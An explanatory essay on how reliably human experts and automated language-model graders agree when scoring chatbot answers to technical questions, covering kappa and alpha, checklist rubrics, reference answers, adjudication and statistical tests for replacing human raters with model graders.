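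Raters should agree more easily on technical correctness than on "information", because they can consult a specification. Agreement is less certain when a single grade covers both correctness and completeness. One panel could decide that an answer without frequency limits deserves at most a 3, while another could allow it a 5 if everything in it is true. Each panel could reach a high kappa, even though their scores for Bard would be two points apart.

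Lee and colleagues mention a similar result from *SummEval*, a 2021 study of computer-written summaries. Crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with one another, and so did experts, but the two groups' grades were uncorrelated.

### When averaging removes errors

None of this means that one expert is as good as five. If raters make their mistakes independently, a panel can be much more accurate than its members. Suppose that every rater has the same chance of spotting that an answer is wrong, and that the panel rejects the answer if more than half of them do. The chance that the panel rejects it is then:

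| One rater's chance | 5 raters | 9 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 27% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 73% | 85% |
| 80% | 94% | 98% | over 99% |

Five experts who each catch 80% of errors will catch 94% by majority vote. But a larger panel is more likely to accept a wrong answer if its members usually miss the error, for example if each has a 40% chance of noticing it.

Another limitation of a MOS is that it averages the grades of raters who notice a mistake with the grades of those who don't. Suppose an answer contains a serious mistake, and raters who notice it give a 2 while the rest give a 5. The MOS will tend towards 2.6 if 80% of raters notice, and towards 3.8 if 40% do. Adding raters brings the score closer to those values, but not to 2. Harsh and lenient raters can balance each other, but missed mistakes don't cancel out, because overlooking a mistake always raises the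 grade.

Independence is also hard to achieve. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of *ρ*, then the average of *k* raters is only as precise as the average of

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five raters are worth 2.3 independent raters, and a thousand are worth 3.3. Shared training could create such a correlation. A shared preference for fluent answers could do the same, even among raters with very different training.

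Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation count shared errors as agreement, so they can't detect them. In an extreme case, two engineers might judge 100 answers entirely by tone, accepting all 50 assertive answers and rejecting all 50 cautious ones. Their kappa would be 1. If the answers contained factual errors as often as Hosking and colleagues found in their own checks, the engineers would be right about only 44 of the 100.

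Average scores can still rank chatbots correctly if raters overlook mistakes equally often in all of them. The results for assertive texts make this doubtful when the chatbots differ in style. If one chatbot writes more confidently than another, raters will probably miss more of its errors and score it too high. Adding raters will narrow the confidence interval around the difference in scores but won't correct this bias.

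## Making technical grading less subjective

Extra raters would still miss some errors. Researchers can catch some of these by changing the grading task, for example by replacing one broad grade with narrower questions or giving raters a specification to check answers against.

### Splitting one grade into separate checks

Soman and Ranjani also used a less subjective method in the same paper. They asked the chatbots which Cradlepoint routers are ruggedised (built for rough conditions), and a full answer had to name eight products. They scored accuracy as the share of the named products that belonged on the list, and completeness as the share of the eight that the chatbot named.

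| Chatbot | Correct products named | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 100% | 37.5% |
| Bard | 3 | 100% | 37.5% |
| LLaMA | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With separate figures for correctness and completeness, experts don't have to decide how many points to take off a list that is correct but less than half complete, as they would have on a single scale from 1 to 5.

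Ericsson's experts could have graded the fourth 5G question, about steering traffic with a single modem, in a similar way. Instead of one grade for relevance, correctness and completeness, they could have answered yes or no to these checks:

1. Does the answer say that one modem can steer traffic between LTE data connections?
2. Does it say that one modem can steer traffic between 5G network slices?
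3. Does it avoid confusing steering with being connected to two networks at once?
4. Does it explain that the choice of slice can depend on the application?
5. Is every other technical statement in the answer correct?

The first two checks are separate because the original question joined them with "or", and an answer could get one right and the other wrong. According to Soman and Ranjani, only GPT-4 would pass the third. An expert who noticed Bard's mistake would answer no to that check, even if they thought it minor, and one who overlooked it would answer yes.

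The fifth check is meant to catch faults that the list's writer did not foresee. It is also the hardest to answer, and experts with different knowledge will still disagree about it.

Adding up the checks would bring back part of the original problem, since an answer that fails only the third check would score four out of five. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, labels each criterion as a must-have or a nice-to-have and gives it a weight. A company could label its checks the same way and reject any answer that fails a must-have, whatever its total score.

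Farinas and colleagues had three raters grade their university chatbot's answers 0, 1 or 2 for groundedness (whether the university policy documents supported the answer) and separately for correctness. Alpha was 0.894 for groundedness, over 39 answers, and 0.687 for correctness, over 43. All three raters agreed on 89.7% of the answers for groundedness and 55.8% for correctness, where they often split between a 1 and a 2.

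Grading the two criteria separately also revealed a weakness that a combined grade could have hidden. On ten questions about postponing exams, every rater gave every answer full marks for groundedness, but correctness averaged only 1.37 out of 2. The chatbot kept to the documents but still did not answer the questions fully or correctly.

Agreement on groundedness fell when the raters graded answers from another version of the same model. Alpha was 0.661 for groundedness and 0.643 for correctness, so much of the difference between the two in the first round may have come from that particular set of answers.

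### Whether narrower questions raise agreement

*LongEval* (2023) compared broad and narrow grading. In one method, people graded how faithful a whole summary was to its source. In the other, they judged small units of the summary, often single clauses, as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged these judgments. Graders agreed with each other more under the narrow method. Some of that gain probably comes from the averaging, which cancels out part of the random error, so the result doesn't prove that people judge a clause more reliably than a summary.

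Other studies have compared how well automated graders agree with people when marking with two categories and with three. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured agreement with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well two sets of marks match, with equal weight for each category. The score averaged about 0.55 when the graders could give partial credit and 0.73 when they could only pass or fail each criterion. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also found better agreement with two categories for all three automated graders it tested on 3,695 marks.

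Part of this improvement comes from having fewer categories. Random marks would score about 0.33 with three equally common categories and 0.50 with two. If we correct for chance on that assumption, as kappa does, the improvement in *ResearchRubrics* is from 0.32 to 0.46.

*RECITE* (2026) found the opposite. Its ten experts judged revised eligibility criteria, the rules on who can take part in a study. When they and an automated grader scored revisions from 0 to 4, their agreement was 0.694, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. It was only 0.292 when both judged whether a revision was acceptable. The first figure includes credit for near misses, and the second is very uncertain, so the real gap may be smaller. Acceptability is also a broad judgment, and two people who agree closely about a revision's quality can disagree about whether it is good enough. The checks for the modem question are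 narrower because each concerns one statement.

A narrow criterion can also be unclear. *Autorubric* (2026) compared an automated grader's yes-or-no marks with a person's. On a question about finding errors in someone else's answer, kappa was above 0.76 for six of the seven criteria. For the seventh, which gave credit for a partial explanation, kappa was −0.385 because the grader tended to accept explanations that the person thought insufficient. Such a criterion needs a rule for how much explanation is enough.

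HealthBench's physicians often disagreed even though its criteria require only a yes or no. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, differences between the criteria explain at most about 7% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depends on how a particular answer meets a particular criterion, so much of the disagreement would remain even if the criteria were better worded. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists did not always improve automated grading, and that unhelpful items often overlapped with ones people had written.

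Separate checks also take more work. With five checks per answer, the Ericsson experts would have given 400 marks instead of 80. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that fatigue, inconsistency and halo effects are a particular problem with finely divided rubrics. A tired rater may start to tick boxes based on a general impression of the answer.

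Kappa also becomes uninformative when nearly every answer passes a check, as with some criteria in *Autorubric*. All four chatbots reached the right conclusion about the modem, so for the first two checks researchers would do better to publish the counts than kappa.

### Reference answers and source documents

A rater who has a reference only has to compare two texts, rather than rely on their own knowledge of a technical subject. This is how two people without specialised legal expertise could reach a kappa of 0.88 on fire-safety law. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports "substantial" to "almost perfect" agreement among people on three sets of questions with free-text answers, although people might agree fairly well on many of those factual questions even without a reference.

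Someone who knows the subject still has to write the reference answer, but only once per question. In the Ericsson study, one good reference answer would have served for twenty grades, since five experts each graded four chatbots. Less specialised raters could then do more of the grading.

Finding the right source can also require judgment. Farinas and colleagues had three people read the ten passages in their chatbot's document collection and mark which ones answered each question. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.553, and the final decision for three questions was that no passage answered them.

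If a reference answer is wrong, raters who follow it will agree with each other as they reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Suppose five of 100 reference answers contain an outdated figure. A chatbot that always gives the current figure can score at most 95%, while one that repeats the outdated figures can score 100%. The raters could agree on every grade for both chatbots.

References for technical products also go out of date. If Cradlepoint had released a ninth ruggedised router, a chatbot that named it would have lost marks for accuracy because the reference listed only eight. For a question about a router's operating conditions, Soman and Ranjani chose the temperature range because it was very unlikely to change. When a fact can change, both the question and the reference need a date and a product or software version.

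Researchers can have several people check the references and criteria before grading starts. The experts who wrote the criteria for *LifeSearch* checked factual requirements against authoritative sources. In *CompareDR* (2026), three reviewers independently decided whether to keep, revise or remove each criterion. They were unanimous in 93.0% of cases, split two to one in 6.5%, and each chose a different action in 0.5%. Agreement this high is easy to reach if reviewers keep almost everything. The 7% of disputed cases are therefore probably the most useful result, because they show which criteria need another look.

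A correct reference can still be too narrow, like the one for the Telugu question about cyclones. If the reference for the 5G bands were based on one source, GPT-4's or LLaMA's frequency limits would be wrong by definition. The researchers could have listed every accepted set of limits, or named a source in the question.

For longer answers, a list of facts the answer must contain is usually safer than a model text, because raters are less likely to penalise different wording. They must still decide whether a differently worded statement means the same thing. The experts in *RECITE* used a fixed rubric to judge whether two versions of a criterion were equivalent, but weighted kappa between them ranged from 0.531 to 0.823.

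Raters can also check answers directly against source documents, as they did when grading groundedness in the university study. This tests whether an answer agrees with the documents, which may be wrong or out of date. Farinas and colleagues wrote their policy documents for the project and based them only loosely on a real university's rules, so a fully grounded answer could mislead a student at that university.

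### Training, discussion and second rounds

Raters usually train on practice items. They grade a few answers, compare their grades with an expert's or one another's, discuss the differences, and then grade the real items alone. James cites studies in which feedback and well-chosen examples made inexperienced raters more consistent. Discussing the real items is a different procedure because it changes the grades that researchers report.

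Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) used such discussions in *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, a study of computer-written summaries of product reviews. Three master's students with experience in the field graded 416 summaries from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Whenever two of their grades were at least two points apart, all three discussed the summary until no grades differed by more than one point. Average alpha rose from 0.50 to 0.80.

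The procedure guaranteed much of the rise from 0.50 to 0.80, because it removed every large disagreement. The 0.80 mainly shows that the raters followed the rule, so the first-round 0.50 is a better guide to how much three similar people would agree if they used the same instructions on their own. In that round, the instructions worked best for faithfulness (alpha 0.63) and coverage of the main points (0.64), both of which raters could check against the reviews. Alpha was only 0.34 for how specific a summary was.

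Researchers have to give raters new items to grade separately to find out whether a discussion has taught them a shared standard. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the four pairs of raters who graded new items this way never reached a kappa of 0.7.

Agreement after discussion is also weaker evidence that the grades are right than agreement between people who graded alone. Suppose that each of three engineers has a 20% chance of missing an error. If they grade alone and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept the wrong answer 0.8% of the time. If two of them adopt the third's opinion, all three will accept it 20% of the time, and the final grades will look the same as if they had graded independently.

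Discussion can still improve the grades. An engineer who has read the new specification can show it to four colleagues who haven't, which will improve the panel's final grade. But if the four are more senior or more confident, they can also persuade the engineer to accept a worse grade. Researchers can keep the benefit of discussion without overstating agreement by recording everyone's grades beforehand and calculating kappa or alpha from those. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports its agreement figures this way so that they reflect the reliability of the rubric and not a consensus reached afterwards.

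Training does not always produce high agreement. Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, had two education experts read conversations in which people worked on a task with AI teammates, and judge how well each person resolved conflicts and managed the project. The researchers had refined the rubric where agreement on sample conversations was low, and the experts had gone through several rounds of calibration. Kappa between the two experts was still only 0.45 to 0.64.

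The training may still have helped, because agreement might have been even lower without it. The experts also had no document they could use to settle disputes about whether someone had handled a conflict well. Raters of technical answers often have one, and training can teach them where to find it and when to consult it.

A rubric can also be too strict. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by level of violence. The researchers aimed for high agreement and achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. In a telecoms test, graders following a rule such as "mark the answer correct if it names both 5G architectures" would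 agree very closely, but they would also pass an answer that mixed the two up.

### Adjudication by a further expert

In adjudication, two raters grade every answer separately, and another expert decides the cases where they disagree. The expert may see both grades and the reasons for them, or may grade the answer without seeing either, which keeps the third opinion independent. Adjudication takes less work than having three people grade everything, and the expert has more time to look up each disputed point.

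Adjudication cannot correct a mistake that both raters make, because the adjudicator sees only the answers they disagree on. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of noticing an error, both will miss it 4% of the time, so even a perfect adjudicator can raise the detection rate only to 96%. If each has a 40% chance, both will miss it 36% of the time, and the limit is 64%. Shared training or a persuasive answer would lower these limits. Also sending the adjudicator a random sample of the undisputed answers would show roughly how many errors both raters missed.

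An adjudicator's decision is still one person's judgment unless others can check what it is based on. For the modem question, citing the relevant passage in the specification would let readers verify the decision and give the next panel a reference.

### Using disagreement to rewrite the questions

Disputed cases can also reveal faults in the questions. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) studied a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions about how fully a research article reports a certain kind of statistical analysis. They had five language models apply it to 38 articles that human experts had already assessed, and looked for the questions on which the models and the experts disagreed most.

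One question was whether an article reported the number of cases in each group for all the statistical models it had tested. The language models often found the numbers for one statistical model and answered yes, while the human raters answered no because the numbers for the others were missing. The researchers split this into one question about the final statistical model and another about all of them. They also replaced vague terms with things a reader could observe, removed follow-up questions that began with "if", and discussed the changes with eight experts.

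Fleiss' kappa among the five models and the human ratings rose from 0.41 with the old checklist to 0.60 with the new one on the same articles. But the researchers had dropped four of the original questions, including one on which the models matched the human ratings only about 10% of the time, and removing the worst questions raises agreement even if the others stay the same. They also converted the old human answers to fit the new questions instead of collecting new answers. On articles about two other topics, kappa was 0.60 and 0.61, so the new checklist seems to work about equally well on those topics. There is no result for the old checklist on them.

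The study compared models' ratings with human ratings, but did not compare human raters with one another. When a model and a person disagree, the question may be unclear or the model may have misread the article. Still, using models to find suspicious questions can save expert time, since a human expert took about 20 minutes per article. A telecoms panel could use disagreements among its own graders in a small pilot. If most disputes were about the fourth check for the modem question, the researchers could rewrite that check and test the new wording on answers nobody had graded yet.

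### When to keep the disagreement

All these remedies treat disagreement as something to reduce. Kraus and Kroll argue that reducing it is right for some tasks and wrong for others. If people count how often a name appears in a document, there is one correct number, and any difference is an error. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, their answers depend partly on their experience and beliefs, and a single "correct" label would hide a real difference between raters. Other tasks fall in between, with clear instructions but some ambiguous cases, such as saying what a blurred picture shows.

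In their own example, a technology company had to choose between two filters for blocking controversial questions to a chatbot. Eighty people judged whether questions on which the filters disagreed called for a subjective or value-based answer. Alpha was 0.21, which would be poor in a test of facts, but the researchers wanted to know the range of users' views. They chose the stricter filter because the replies to most of the questions leaned towards yes. But they averaged the replies to each question, with yes as 1, maybe as 2 and no as 3, so a mean of 2 could come from people who were all unsure or from two groups with opposite views, as with a MOS of 3.0.

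Publishing how many raters gave each grade avoids this problem. Borgohain and Mariathas add that it would let readers distinguish a medical chatbot that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. But making that distinction takes more raters than most studies have. In the HealthBench data, 94.1% of cases have exactly two raters, and when two raters disagree, neither is in the minority.

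Disagreement between graders isn't always a sign of real controversy. The HealthBench physicians disagreed more when questions were unclear, but not when the medicine was unsettled. Rewriting an unclear question would be more useful than keeping its full distribution of grades, which preserves the effects of bad wording.

Agreement between raters varies by subject. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.476 for science and technology and 0.371 for daily life. But a single technical test can contain both questions that raters tend to agree on and questions that they don't. The Ericsson question about the uses of mid-band 5G is open-ended, and experts can reasonably differ over which uses matter most to a customer. For a question like this, the full set of grades is more informative than a forced consensus.

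Whether a modem can steer traffic between network slices is a factual question. If four experts say yes and one says no, the split reflects differences in their knowledge, and someone should check the specification. The original marks are still worth publishing because they show how often experienced engineers get the point wrong. If the specification is ambiguous or changes between releases, the question should name the release.

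The same distinction can apply within a single answer. *LifeSearch* labels each criterion as objective or subjective. A telecoms study could do the same, then use the documents to settle disputes about the objective criteria and report the spread of opinion on the subjective ones, such as whether a customer would find an explanation useful.

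## Human agreement as the standard for automated graders

Researchers now often use these statistics to decide whether a language model can take over the grading. People and the model grade the same sample of answers, and the researchers accept the model if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This gives the model a realistic target. A kappa of 0.65 between model and person would be poor if two people reached 0.95, but respectable if they reached only 0.70. The method also treats people's grades as the standard, even when those grades are faulty.

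### Comparing pairs and replacing a rater

*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the two most common tests. It describes a system that writes surveys of scientific literature. Human experts and an automated grader compared pairs of surveys and chose the better one or called a tie. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.646 between the grader and an expert, and 0.696 between two experts.

The other test replaces one expert on the panel with the grader and recalculates the panel's agreement. Fleiss' kappa was 0.658 for the all-human panel, 0.640 when the grader replaced one expert, and 0.246 when random choices did.

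A replacement test can make a poor grader look harmless, because each member of a panel of *k* raters belongs to only 2/*k* of the pairs. If people agree with one another at a level *h*, and the grader agrees with each of them at a level *g*, the new panel's agreement is roughly

[(k − 2) × h + 2 × g] / k.

Suppose that the average agreement between two human raters, *h*, is 0.60, and the average agreement between the grader and a human, *g*, is only 0.40. Replacing one human with the grader lowers average pairwise agreement to 0.47 in a panel of three, but only to 0.52 in a panel of five and 0.56 in a panel of ten. The grader is equally poor in each case, so a replacement result should be reported with *h* and *g*.

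The replacement test can miss large differences in how well a model matches human raters on different criteria. In an early use of the test, *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) had five crowdworkers rate each of 3,500 short explanations of answers to commonsense questions, then replaced a random rater with a model. With the larger models, Krippendorff's alpha stayed the same or rose on most criteria. But the best model's rank correlation with the majority vote of the five people ranged from 0.54, for whether an explanation contained unnecessary information, to 0.93.

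Brassard and colleagues also tried models as extra raters. Two people and a model came closer to the five-person vote (a correlation of 0.83) than two people alone (0.81), but three people came closest (0.89). This comparison favours the third person somewhat, since that person's vote is part of the five-person result. The researchers advise against replacing human raters completely.

### Agreement with an average

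An automated grader will usually agree better with the average of several people's ratings than with any one person's, because averaging removes some random error. Comparing the grader's agreement with that average to the agreement between two individuals therefore overstates how well the grader performs relative to a person.

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had three small language models grade how well English sentences kept their meaning after translation into another language and back. Three professional linguists graded 300 of the same sentence pairs on a scale of 1 to 5.

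| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One linguist with another | 0.71 |
| One grader with one linguist | 0.65 |
| Mean of three graders with mean of three linguists | 0.78 |

Burkert and colleagues describe the 0.78 as at least as high as the agreement among the linguists. When raters are compared individually, however, the graders' correlation is slightly lower, at 0.65 against 0.71 for the linguists. The 0.78 should be compared with the correlation between two panels of three linguists, which the Spearman–Brown formula predicts would be 0.88.

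Averaging accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.65 to 0.78. The graders correlated at 0.83 with one another, so the expected correlation between the two means is

0.65 / √{[(1 + 2 × 0.83) / 3] × [(1 + 2 × 0.71) / 3]} = 0.77.

The 0.78 is still useful because M-GATE's published scores are averages of the three graders' scores. It measures how closely those averages follow the scores of a panel of linguists, but it doesn't show that the graders are as good as linguists.

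A study of emotional support has the same problem in its figures, and its authors warn readers about it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked two clinically trained experts and two language models to rate a chatbot's replies to people in distress. They rated how far each reply soothed the writer, reframed the situation, or endorsed the writer's own view of it. If two experts agree at a level *r*, a third expert of the same kind should agree with their average at about

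r / √[(1 + r) / 2].

The table applies this formula to the published weighted kappas. The estimates are rough because the formula is meant for correlations.

| Behaviour | Expert with expert | Third expert with average (estimate) | Qwen with average | Claude with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

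Qwen's apparent lead over the experts on reframing disappears once the estimate for a third expert is taken into account. On endorsement, both graders stay ahead, and averaging explains only about a third of their lead. But with only 60 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the graders may be no better than a third expert would have been.

### Easy items and uneven strictness

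A grader's agreement with people also depends on how many of the items are easy. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, present a dataset called UPHELD, in which five people compared a model's next line in a conversation with the line a professional writer had written. All five gave the same rating in about a quarter of cases. Automated graders matched the most common human rating much more often in those cases than in the others:

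| People who chose the most common rating | Grader using a 1 to 5 scale | Grader answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four of five | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The five-point grader would score 0.44 if raters were unanimous on a quarter of the sample and had majorities of three or four on the rest, and 0.57 if they were unanimous on three quarters. Unanimous items are easy to add. Subasic and colleagues included some randomly chosen lines and some rewordings of the writer's own line as checks, and people agreed most on those.

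Easy items raise human agreement too, which narrows the gap between a weak grader and people. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are so clear that any two raters, human or automated, agree on 98% of them. On the other 20, two engineers agree 80% of the time, and an engineer and the grader only 55%. Overall agreement is 94% between engineers and 89% with the grader, a gap of five points, compared with 25 points on the hard answers alone. *Beyond correlation* (2024) warns that a single overall correlation can hide discrepancies like this, and examines items separately according to how uncertain the human ratings are.

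Automated graders can also agree well with people yet differ in strictness, like the fire-safety grader that failed more answers than people did. M-GATE's graders scored answers 0.21 points lower than the linguists did on average. A constant difference wouldn't affect the ranking of models, but this one varied by language. The graders were 0.29 points stricter for the languages with the most digital text and resources, and no stricter for those with the least. M-GATE's scores may therefore understate the gap between the two groups of languages by about 0.3 points.

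### Tests with a stated margin

"About as well as people" is too vague to settle whether a kappa of 0.646 is close enough to 0.696. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure that gives a definite result. They set one person aside and measure, for each item, how well that person's grade and the model's grade each match the grades of the other people. Because both are compared with the same group, averaging gives neither an advantage.

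On each item, the model or the person gets a point for matching the group more closely, and both get a point if they tie. A t-test then shows whether the model's share of points is reliably no more than a chosen margin below the person's. The margin allows for the higher cost of human grading. The researchers repeat the test for each person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

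In an invented case with 100 answers, an engineer matches the group better on 20, the model does better on 15, and they tie on 65. The engineer has 85 points and the model 80. With a margin of 0.15, the test statistic is

t = (0.05 − 0.15) / (0.592 / √100) = −1.69,

which just passes the usual limit of −1.66 for a single comparison. With a margin of 0.10, *t* is −0.84 and the model fails. Researchers therefore need to choose the margin before they see the grades. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Ericsson had enough experts for such a test, but sixteen answers would have been too few.

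This test requires the same people to grade every item, which large projects can seldom arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, need only three human ratings per item, from any raters. Their program repeatedly resamples the items, draws three ratings for each, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. For panels of three, the permitted loss is

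margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

At a human alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04. The model passes if the loss stays within the margin in at least 95% of the samples.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95. Some of that increase may be luck, since each extra attempt gives a model another chance to pass. Testing on a fresh sample would show how much.

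The results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one dataset, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. Alpha among the human raters there was 0.90, and the best panel containing a model reached only 0.61. A grader that passes for one criterion therefore needs a new test for the next, though about 100 items were often enough for a test.

### When people barely agree

If people barely agree on a criterion, a sample of their grades can't show whether a grader is good or bad at it, so even a grader that answers at random can pass the test. By the formula for replacing a rater, a random grader cuts the agreement of a three-person panel to about a third of its original value. Agreement then falls by 0.40 if human alpha is 0.60, which is ten times the margin, but by only 0.04 if human alpha is 0.06, which is well within a margin of 0.094. In simulations by Omar and colleagues,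 random graders began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

A low correlation with human ratings can be just as uninformative about a grader. Chi and colleagues also had 94 members of the public rate the chatbot's emotional support, and one person's ratings for endorsement had a reliability of 0.08. Even a perfect grader would be expected to correlate with those ratings at only √0.08, or about 0.28.

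Better instructions, more ratings per item, or different raters might help. Agreement between the experts reached 0.40 on the same criterion. Both experts saw endorsement in 30 cases, but a majority of the public raters noticed it in only 18 of them. With the experts' judgment as the reference, a grader that matched the public majority perfectly would miss the other 12.

### When several grades are defensible

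People can also disagree because more than one grade is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, 2025) distinguish a forced choice, where the rater must pick one option, from a response set, where the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

Suppose engineers must say whether an answer about 5G frequency bands is complete. Thirty per cent think only "yes" is reasonable, 40% think only "no" is, and 30% could accept either. The share of the panel calling the answer complete is 60% if everyone in the last group chooses "yes" but 30% if they all choose "no", so the majority verdict can change without anyone changing their view of the answer. A grader that settles such cases differently from the panel will seem to disagree with it, even when many of the engineers would accept its grades. Response sets, which record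 every option a rater finds reasonable, would show that 60% accept "yes" and 70% accept "no".

Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as graders of toxic language. The model selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Most existing datasets contain only forced choices, so researchers have to estimate the response sets, which are the options each rater considers reasonable. Their method assumes that raters with the same response set choose between its options with the same probabilities, which may not be true. New studies can avoid this assumption by asking raters for their response sets directly, or by adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable.

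An automated grader can also agree with people too closely. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the panel with a model had a higher alpha than the all-human panel. This is good if each item has one correct grade, but on a matter of opinion it may mean that the model's grades match the majority's and obscure other views. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version of their test, in which a model fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. If raters belong to known groups, such as network engineers and customer-support staff on a telecoms panel, researchers can also test the model within each group.

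### Mistakes that graders share with people

Tests that compare an automated grader with human raters can't detect shared mistakes, and neither can the agreement statistics they use. A grader that favours fluent, assertive answers as people do will pass, then repeat the human raters' oversights on every answer it grades.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a technical error, and three engineers all notice the same five errors but miss the other 15 because the wording is confident. A grader with the same weakness rejects the same five answers and has a kappa of 1 with each engineer. A second grader checks the specifications and correctly rejects all 20. It agrees with the engineers on 85% of the answers, but chance agreement is 77%, so its kappa is only 0.35. Since the engineers' kappa with one another is 1, researchers would accept the first grader and reject the second.

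Human agreement is a safer standard when people are nearly always right. One dataset that Omar and colleagues used consists of photographs with known labels, and individual people identified the photographs correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The engineering practitioners who diagnosed equipment faults in *DiagnosticIQ* were right only 45% of the time, so agreement with them would be much weaker evidence of accuracy.

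For technical answers, researchers can include items with known errors, either by planting mistakes in correct answers or by checking a small sample against the specifications. They can then report how many of those errors the human raters and the automated grader each caught. In the invented example, the engineers and the first automated grader would each catch five of the 20 errors, and the second would catch all 20.
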